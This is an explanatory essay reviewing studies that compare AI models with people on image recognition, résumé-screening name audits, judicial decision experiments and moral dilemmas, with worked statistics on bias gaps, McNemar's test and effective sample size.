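The best networks now classify some distorted pictures more accurately than people do. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six new distortions, because networks trained on web pictures have already seen plenty of blur and noise. One replaces each tile of a picture with another picture of a similar color, and another pastes on hundreds of small "stickers". Nineteen people classified 11,400 pictures in all, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The average person got 47% right and the best person 55%, while the best network got 67.5%. GPT-4o, which accepts both text and images, got 54%.

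Error consistency between the networks and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart's caption, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks succeed in a different way from people. That is plausible for the stickers, which hide about 92% of the object at full strength, so a network may be using the background. But each picture had only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how well two people would have agreed. In the earlier experiments, error consistency between two people was 0.33 and 0.43, so a network at 0.45 might agree with a person about as well as another person does.

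Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, built pictures that pairs of networks would label differently. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one network confidently labeled the picture as, say, a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with no time limit. All the networks had gone through adversarial training, which makes them resistant to tiny changes designed to fool them. Some researchers had hoped this training would also make networks see more like people.

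The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Each of the four networks, tested on pictures built to make it disagree with another network, predicted the answer between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers, any human answer agrees with exactly one of them. But the narrow range shows that none of the four matched people's answers clearly better than the others.

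The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Brief exposure can't explain this gap, because people could look for as long as they liked. But the pictures are deliberately unusual, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how large it would be for everyday photographs.

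### Models that read both text and images

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues had used, and compared the models' answers with those of the ten people in the original study. The models included 23 commercial ones that answer in text. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, who averaged 72%. Only four matched or exceeded the average error consistency between two people, which was 0.49.

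| Respondent | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 |

Newer versions of these models exist, but the results already indicate that a machine can make errors as human as another person's. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.59 does not make it more human than people, since pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 and the most typical person scored 0.62 against the whole group. With only 80 pictures, the intervals are also wide, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human figure of 0.49.

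Comparing accuracy is less fair than comparing errors, because people saw each silhouette for only 200 milliseconds and the models had no such limit. The accuracy results therefore don't show that 34 models are better than people at recognizing silhouettes in general.

Newer, more accurate models do not necessarily make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than 4.6 but scored much lower on error consistency. Size may help in some tasks. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests how models perceive the look of materials, larger models tended to agree with people more than smaller ones.

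A model can also resemble people on one visual task and not on another. Athreya and Malladi showed the same models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the usual human answer 40% of the time, and GPT-5.5 gave it 56% of the time. Always naming the first object would have matched the usual human answer 39% of the time.

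## Résumé screening: the employer discrimination audit repeated on language models

Researchers can count errors in an image-recognition test because every picture has a correct answer. They can seldom score hiring decisions this way, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. But a matched pair of applications with different names can show whether the name influences employers, even if nobody knows who the best candidate was.

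Social scientists have tested employers this way for at least fifty years, in experiments called correspondence audits. More recently, they have begun giving language models the same kind of job application.

### How a correspondence audit works

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, audited 108 large companies in the following steps:

1. They picked up to 125 entry-level openings at each company, each in a different county.
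2. They invented applicants, and software gave each one a nearby high school, two or three earlier jobs, a date of birth and working contact details.
3. They signaled race through names. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it are of one race. In each pair of applications, one got a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, at random.
4. They sent most openings four pairs, a day or two apart so that employers would not become suspicious.
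5. They counted how many applicants the employer tried to reach by phone, email or text within 30 days, and subtracted the rate for Black names from the rate for White names.

The two applications in a pair listed different schools, jobs and other details, since an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. Kline and colleagues drew these details at random for each applicant, so that the differences would average out over thousands of applications.

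Names can also signal social class, but the researchers found no clear differences in employers' reply rates between first names within the same race and sex. This suggests that the names mattered mainly as signals of race.

### What employers did

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit in 2004, after answering help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago. White-coded names got 50% more callbacks than Black-coded names, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The callback rate was about 6.5% for Black-coded names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for White-coded names.

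Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications and found a smaller gap. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a difference of 2.1 points, or 9% of the lower rate. (Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points for the same study, which they describe as the gap within employers after an adjustment for occupation.)

Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could say with high confidence that 23 companies discriminated. Men and women heard back equally often on average because companies that favored men offset those that favored women. Applicants over 40 heard back 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones.

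The gap also depends on the job. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analyzed 36,880 applications they had sent in 2016 and 2017 for fictitious new graduates. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's in management, but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative jobs. The human baseline for a model is therefore a range, and a fair comparison would use similar jobs.

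### The same audit on fourteen models

Gao and colleagues modeled their audit on the one by Kline and colleagues. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings from a similar set of companies and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name.

The researchers told each model that it was a hiring manager deciding whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. They gave it the posting and one profile, and asked for a single word, "yes" or "no". They set the temperature to zero and used the same prompt for all fourteen models.

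In the table, a positive gap favors White-coded or male names and a negative gap favors Black-coded or female names. An asterisk marks a gap that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models.

| Model | "Yes" rate | Only the White-coded name got "yes" | Only the Black-coded name got "yes" | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
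| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67* | −0.18 |
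| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favored White-coded names and the only one that clearly favored men. All the others came out in 2024 or later and either had no clear racial gap or favored Black-coded names. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models. The newer models come from eight companies, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from the older generation.

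### Working out the gap from the pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Those pairs cancel out, so the gap comes entirely from the 1,396 pairs with different answers:

race gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 points

If the race that a name suggests made no difference, these 1,396 pairs should split roughly evenly, with about 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

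χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves no real doubt that the gap exists. The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, and when the researchers allowed for that, the 95% interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, but it gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12% of them. Gemma 4 had a significant gap but gave different answers in only 2.3%. A change of name was therefore more likely to coincide with a change of decision under GPT-oss-120b, even though its smaller gap makes it look fairer. In the terms of the essay-grading example, GPT-oss-120b had little bias but a lot of noise. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with names, because commercial services do not always return the same answer even at zero temperature. Sending each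 profile twice under the same name would have shown how often answers change when the name does not.

GPT-oss-120b also answered "yes" to 13% of the profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is a reason not to rely too much on that model's results.

### Two points can mean different things

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was 2.12 percentage points, close to the employers' 2.1. Employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, so their gap meant 9% more replies for White names. Because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about nine in ten, its gap meant only about 2% more "yes" answers for White names, though it also rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often.

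US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb flags a hiring process if one group's success rate is 80% or less of another's. Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers would fail it, with a ratio of about 67%. The employers in the larger audit would pass as a group, with 92%, and every model would pass on race. Claude 3 Haiku would fail on gender, because its "yes" rate for men was about 79% of its rate for women.

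### How similar the two tests were

The models' test was more tightly controlled than the employers', because the models' profiles were identical except for the name. In most other respects, it was a simplified version of the employers' test. Employers received a complete application through their own website, often with a formatted résumé. The models received a short structured profile and the job posting's company, title, location and date.

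Employers also had to choose among several applicants for a limited number of places. The models considered one candidate at a time and could advance everyone, as GPT-3.5-turbo nearly did. A recruiter who can call only three people has to make fine distinctions, so a small preference may matter more than it would if each candidate were judged separately.

The employers didn't know they were in a study, but a model may recognize that it is being tested. The models also had to answer in one word, and Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. An employer who used such a model would probably let it reason, and we can't tell from this study whether that would widen, close or reverse the gap.

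The employers' 2.1-point gap is an average over 108 companies, while each figure for a model describes one respondent. Some of those companies may also have used software to screen applications, so "employers" is a more accurate name for this baseline than "people". Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website.

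Given these differences, the audit is good evidence of the direction of bias in fourteen models under one prompt, but much weaker evidence that a company would discriminate less if it replaced its recruiters with one of those models.

### Other questions give other answers

A more detailed test, using real applications, also found that models tended to favor women and minorities. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. The researchers took 801 applicants' résumés and interview transcripts and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed other clues such as references to a husband or wife. Eight models then summarized each candidate's qualifications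 and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5. An earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes the method in detail.

The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly above White ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompts, supplied only the résumés, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the real district's name with that of a mostly White district.

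GPT-3.5 therefore showed opposite biases in this study and in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but their tasks also differed. In this study, the model gave a considered score to a teacher with a full file, while in the audit it gave a one-word decision about an entry-level applicant with a short profile. If the task can reverse the direction of a model's bias, the model's age can't fully explain the reversal between generations.

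In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they mostly rated women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, though it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. A company that audited only the hiring decisions would conclude that women had the advantage.

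The wording of the job ad can matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Women got lower recommendation scores for jobs whose ads used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and non-White candidates got lower scores when an ad asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". The profiles stated the candidate's gender or race, which real résumés seldom do, and the ads for the gender test also had different job titles. The results are better evidence that ads can trigger bias than of how large that bias would be in practice.

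A name swap borrowed from studies of employers can also miss biases that employers don't have. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models favor résumés they wrote themselves over résumés written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

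### Whether post-training explains the reversal

Post-training is the later stage of training that makes a text predictor, or "base" model, follow instructions. Developers also use it to discourage unwanted behavior, including discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that post-training overcorrected, and Gao and colleagues think it may explain the change after 2023. Neither team tested the idea, which would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

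Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made that comparison for ten models whose developers had published both versions. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and they varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. They gave each pair to the model 20 times and reversed the order of the candidates halfway through.

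On average, post-training moved choices toward Black and female candidates by between 1.1 and 1.5 points. But without two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average racial shift was close to zero. Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point bias against Black candidates to almost none, and Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1 point in their favor. Post-training may therefore have removed a bias from some models, but it doesn't seem to push models in general toward Black candidates.

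The effect on age was larger and more consistent than the effects on race and gender. Post-training made models 3.6 points less likely to choose an older candidate, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Post-training also made the models' choices depend more on how well a candidate's skills and experience fit the job.

### Asking the same question again

An audit of employers can establish an average, but it provides little evidence about a particular rejection. Kline and colleagues showed that employers discriminated against applicants with Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their sample, but they couldn't show that a given applicant would have got a call under another name. Testing that would require the same recruiter to read the application again under the other name, without being influenced by the first reading.

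Discrimination is hard to prove in court because people may lie about their reasons or, as in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, not know them. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms remove this obstacle. An investigator can take a real applicant's file, change one feature, run the algorithm again and see whether the decision changes. The investigator only has to be able to run the algorithm, not understand its code.

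This advantage depends on access. Kleinberg and colleagues call for rules that would make companies keep the algorithm and its training data and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A rejected applicant can't rerun such a tool without the company's cooperation, and if the company has since changed the model or the prompt, a new run may not reproduce the original decision.

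Part of the argument also fits language models less well. Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind algorithms that learn from records to predict a stated outcome, such as a salesperson's future revenue. An investigator can ask whether that outcome was a fair choice. A language model with a short hiring prompt has no such outcome to inspect, and Gaebler and colleagues compare it to a human evaluator with an intuitive idea of what makes a good candidate. An investigator can still change the applicant's name and rerun the model, which may be the most useful part of the proposal.

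However many times an audit is rerun, it tests only the feature it changes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the differences in ratings between groups stayed much the same, and models could still infer race and gender accurately from the remaining text. The rating differences may partly reflect real differences in qualifications. But a model that never received names would pass every name-swap test, even if it penalized a group because of other details in the application.

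### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Many companies use a model to recommend candidates and leave the decision to a person, who might catch a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants saw five candidates for a job and had four minutes to choose three. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped reveal participants who weren't paying attention.

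Participants first chose without advice, then made three more choices with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. They had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one group by two to one. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favored White candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

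| Advice | Advice favored White candidates | Participants favored White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always for the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate biases in the advice almost exactly and resisted extreme ones only a little. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. When it always favored the non-White group for high-status jobs, they were about 45 points less likely to favor White candidates than when they had no advice.

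Participants' willingness to follow the advice may be less worrying than it looks. They had little time and four equally good candidates, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one. They also saw only one set of recommendations at a time, which gave them little reason to suspect a pattern. The experiment would have been a harder test of human review if the advice had favored weaker candidates. The balanced choices participants made without advice also don't show that recruiters no longer discriminate, because these participants knew they were in a study and the résumés mentioned groups such as a Black student union.

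The moderate bias was also much larger than any gap that Gao and colleagues found. Wilson and colleagues based it on the top tenth of résumés ranked by three models according to their similarity to a job description. When White and Black candidates were compared, about 83% of those places went to White candidates. The difference may come partly from the models, but ranking can also turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in who reaches the top. Whether reviewers would notice or correct a gap of two or three points is a separate question, and such a gap would be hard to see in a shortlist of five.

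## Court appeals and moral dilemmas: experiments on people rerun on models

Employers have no good reason to consider the name on a résumé, so treating résumés differently because of the name counts as a bias. Court decisions are harder to assess because lawyers disagree about what judges should consider. Formalists hold that judges should apply statutes and precedents (earlier rulings on the same point) and little else. Legal realists say that judges have always weighed fairness and consequences too. The legal scholar Holger Spamann and his co-authors have tested judges with probes that vary the law and the parties separately. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have given two of those tests to language models.

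### One appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The written arguments dealt with one easily understood legal question. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance, and the lower court's ruling either followed a precedent or departed from it. This two-by-two design gave four versions of the case, and each judge had 55 minutes to decide one. The number of judges is 31 in later papers and 32 in an abstract of the original study, so about eight judges decided each version.

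The researchers use one set of judges to measure the effects of both sympathy and precedent. For sympathy, they compare all the judges who got one defendant with all those who got the other, whichever precedent they saw. They then regroup the same judges by precedent to measure its effect.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

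"No detectable effect" is a weak finding with so few judges. If about half of them uphold the ruling, a comparison of 16 judges with 15 has a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points, so the precedent could have swayed several judges without producing a detectable effect. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) provides better evidence from a similar experiment on 299 judges from seven countries. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and its estimated size was smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

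In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2023) gave the appeal to 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike with the judges, precedent was strongly associated with the students' decisions and sympathy was not. The students also consulted the documents differently and gave different written reasons.

### GPT-4o decides the appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. This pattern resembled the students' and was the opposite of the judges'.

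Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 abstract reports "little success" with such prompts, and the October revision reports no success.

Claude drafted, and Posner and Saran lightly edited, a summary of the study titled *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. Failed prompts can't establish that, because networks with the same architecture can behave very differently after different training. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner offered a more plausible explanation, which is that models learn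 law from judicial opinions, and these give the official reasons for decisions but leave out whatever else moved the judge. A model trained on written reasons like those in the war crimes experiment would learn that precedent decides cases and that the defendant's character doesn't.

The judges and GPT-4o took similar but not identical tests. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) reports that GPT-4o received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The judges had a time limit and knew that their decisions would not send a real defendant to prison or set one free. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says she normally reads the briefs, does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks. The experiment therefore shows how judges decide in under an hour, when first impressions may have more influence than they do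 in court. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the original study or the real case behind it.

### A car accident and two states' laws

In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The parties had ties to both Kansas and Nebraska, and the question was which state's law applied.

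Some US states settle such questions with a fixed rule, applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a flexible test, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment assigned some judges to a court in Wyoming, which has the fixed rule, and others to one in South Dakota, which has the flexible test. It also switched the roles of Kansas and Nebraska and varied which side was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

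Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. They also found no effect of sympathy, which had a large effect in the war crimes appeal.

In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the accident case to GPT-5, which chose the legally correct state's law every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, though some other models made errors. The judges chose correctly about half the time.

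| Case | Respondent | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | none detected | 45 points |
| War crimes appeal | 91 law students | strong | none found |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | strong | none found |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | weak at best | none found |
| Car accident | GPT-5 | correct every time | none |

Judges could score one half by guessing or by being perfectly consistent. In an earlier version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a separate summary, they add that judges who should have used the flexible test tended to apply the place-of-accident rule instead. The table shows how two imaginary judges would score if each always followed one of these habits, assuming that the flexible test favors the state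 where both parties live.

| The court's method | Accident in | Both parties live in | Correct law | Judge who always avoids the cap | Judge who always uses the place of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | state with cap | state without cap | cap | wrong | right |
| Fixed rule | state without cap | state with cap | no cap | right | right |
| Flexible test | state with cap | state without cap | no cap | right | wrong |
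| Flexible test | state without cap | state with cap | cap | wrong | wrong |

Both imaginary judges get two out of four right, the same as someone flipping a coin, so a score of 50% could reflect a bias toward generous awards, an outdated rule or noise.

### Whether departing from the rule is an error

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. Posner and Saran add that some departures may be legitimate, since a flexible test gives judges discretion. In *Judge AI*, they go further, arguing that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result.

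They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals because it decides like a law student, and students make worse judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in his lecture. But students may be worse than judges at many things, such as assessing witnesses or running a trial, and still be better at applying a precedent. The argument works only if the difference measured here is part of what makes professional judges better, which is the point in dispute.

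The argument that the judges erred is strongest in the war crimes appeal. Spamann and Klöhn chose legally irrelevant characteristics, yet two defendants with the same legal claim could expect different results. The judges didn't argue in their written reasons that the defendant's character justified a different outcome, so a higher court would have had no such argument to review.

In the accident case, discretion explains some departures better than others. A judge who avoids a cap on damages may be trying to compensate an injured person fairly. But a judge who applies the old fixed rule when the law provides a flexible test is giving up discretion, which looks more like habit or a misunderstanding. Norton's account of her own work is fairly formalist. She says that if the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps with a footnote urging the higher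 court to reconsider. Self-reports are weak evidence of behavior, but hers suggests that at least some judges would regard these departures as mistakes.

The experiments measure how much each feature changes a decision, not how much it should, so they can't settle the dispute. They do narrow it, because someone who prefers the judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal has to defend letting this defendant's character influence this legal question, which is harder than defending discretion in general.

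Another possible standard is judges' average decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares prison sentences given by models and judges with the judges' average sentence, on the grounds that nobody knows the correct one. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately.

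A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose three judges give sentences of 3, 4 and 8 years, an average of 5, and a model gives 6. The judges' sentences differ from 5 years by an average of 2 years, and the model's by only 1. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the judges miss it by an average of 2 years and the model by 3. Closeness to the average is good evidence that the model avoids the extremes, which matters to defendants who might otherwise draw the harshest judge. But if judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient, the average has the same bias.

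### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models can be more biased than people, although the court experiments could suggest otherwise. In their first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule for a better overall result, the models favored doing nothing more often than people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias.

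People disagree about whether omission bias is an error, as they do about judicial discretion. Many moral philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction may be a considered position. The second study, with 474 people, found a bias in models that is much harder to defend. The researchers reworded the questions so that "no" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most models leaned toward "no" either way, so their advice could reverse when only the wording changed. People did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in models on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

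The reworded question also makes it possible to separate the two biases. Let A be the share of answers that favor inaction when "no" means inaction, and B the share when "yes" means inaction. If the two tendencies simply add up, then

overall preference for inaction = (A + B) / 2

pull toward "no" = (A − B) / 2

Suppose a model favors inaction 90% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second. Its overall preference for inaction is 70%, and the word "no" moves it 20 points in either direction. A study that used only the first wording would report 90% and overstate the omission bias.

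This probe works even when people disagree about the right answer to the dilemma. Formalists and realists, or people with opposite moral views, can all accept that a choice should not depend on whether the question's wording makes it a "yes" or a "no". The court experiments had no such test for the judges, because each judge decided only once.

### Post-training and human-likeness

Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably came from this fine-tuning. It is part of post-training, which may also have changed models' biases in hiring. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of post-training across hundreds of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts from 208,021 people who gave almost 26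 million responses.

One experiment showed people compound words and asked them to press one key if the word exists in English and another if it doesn't. One participant pressed the key for "doesn't exist" at "seaplane". A model that predicts people well should leave some room for such slips. Binz and colleagues therefore scored models by the probability they gave to the response that the person actually made:

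score = −log P(the person's response)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the "seaplane" mistake a probability of 20% would score 1.6 on that item, and a model that gave it 1% would score 4.6, even though the second model is better at English.

Across three families of open models, post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Researchers usually consider even 0.2 a small effect. But in Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap from instruction training grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

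Greater certainty can't fully explain why post-training made models less human-like. If post-training only made models more certain of their answers, they would miss the noise in human behavior, but their most likely answer would match the person's as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like, however. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model, even on new tasks.

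Cheung's study found biases in models that were stronger than people's, and one that people didn't have. Yet Binz and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which human biases fade, and suggest that training models to give correct answers removes these biases. A model can become less human-like by making fewer of people's mistakes or by making new ones, so a lower score for human-likeness doesn't mean the model is less biased.

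The finding is also only indirect evidence about GPT-4o's formalism. Binz and colleagues tested open models, and their average covers tasks very different from deciding an appeal. Giving the war crimes case to a base model and its post-trained version would be a better test of whether post-training makes models more formalist.

### Thirty-one judges and one model asked 31 times

A researcher who puts an appeal to one model 31 times gets repeated samples from one respondent, not decisions from 31 judges with different educations, careers and beliefs. Both datasets have 31 rows, and a statistical test will treat them the same way unless the researcher accounts for the difference.

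Take an imaginary model with no randomness that upholds the ruling whenever it follows precedent and overturns it whenever it doesn't. A researcher asks it 16 times with one version and 15 times with the other. Fisher's exact test, a common test for small counts, gives the probability of so perfect a split if the version made no difference:

p = 1 / (number of ways to choose 15 items from 31) = 1 / 300,540,195

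The evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers, one for each version, gave the researcher all the information, and the other 29 were copies. The result shows that this model treats these two texts differently. It provides almost no evidence about whether other models would, or whether this one would if the prompt were worded differently.

Real models usually have some randomness, so repeated answers are not exact copies. The standard correction depends on ρ, the share of all variation in answers that lies between respondents instead of within one of them. If one respondent gives n answers, they are worth about

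effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent respondents.

| ρ | Value of 31 answers | Value of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless ρ is close to zero, asking the same model again soon adds little information, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. Treating 1,000 answers as 1,000 respondents will make nearly any difference statistically significant. Estimating ρ requires several models, and even those may not be independent if they were trained on much of the same text.

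A model that gives the same answer 31 times is more consistent than the group of judges, but nobody can tell whether it is more consistent than an individual judge, because each judge decided only once.

The averages also hide differences between individual judges. If we take the sample at face value, the 45-point sympathy effect means that at least 45% of the judges would have decided differently with the other defendant. As many as 55% may have been as indifferent to sympathy as GPT-4o. The comparison shows only that GPT-4o differs from the judges' average, and it could be much like half of them, so it doesn't establish Posner and Saran's conclusion that the AI is "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

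Researchers sometimes try to simulate a population with one model by giving it personas, such as the age, nationality and education of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this with the details of real participants. The benefit for predicting an individual's responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Personas may still help reproduce a group's average answers, as earlier studies found. But researchers can't assume that a prompt describing 31 different judges will produce the range of decisions that 31 judges would make.

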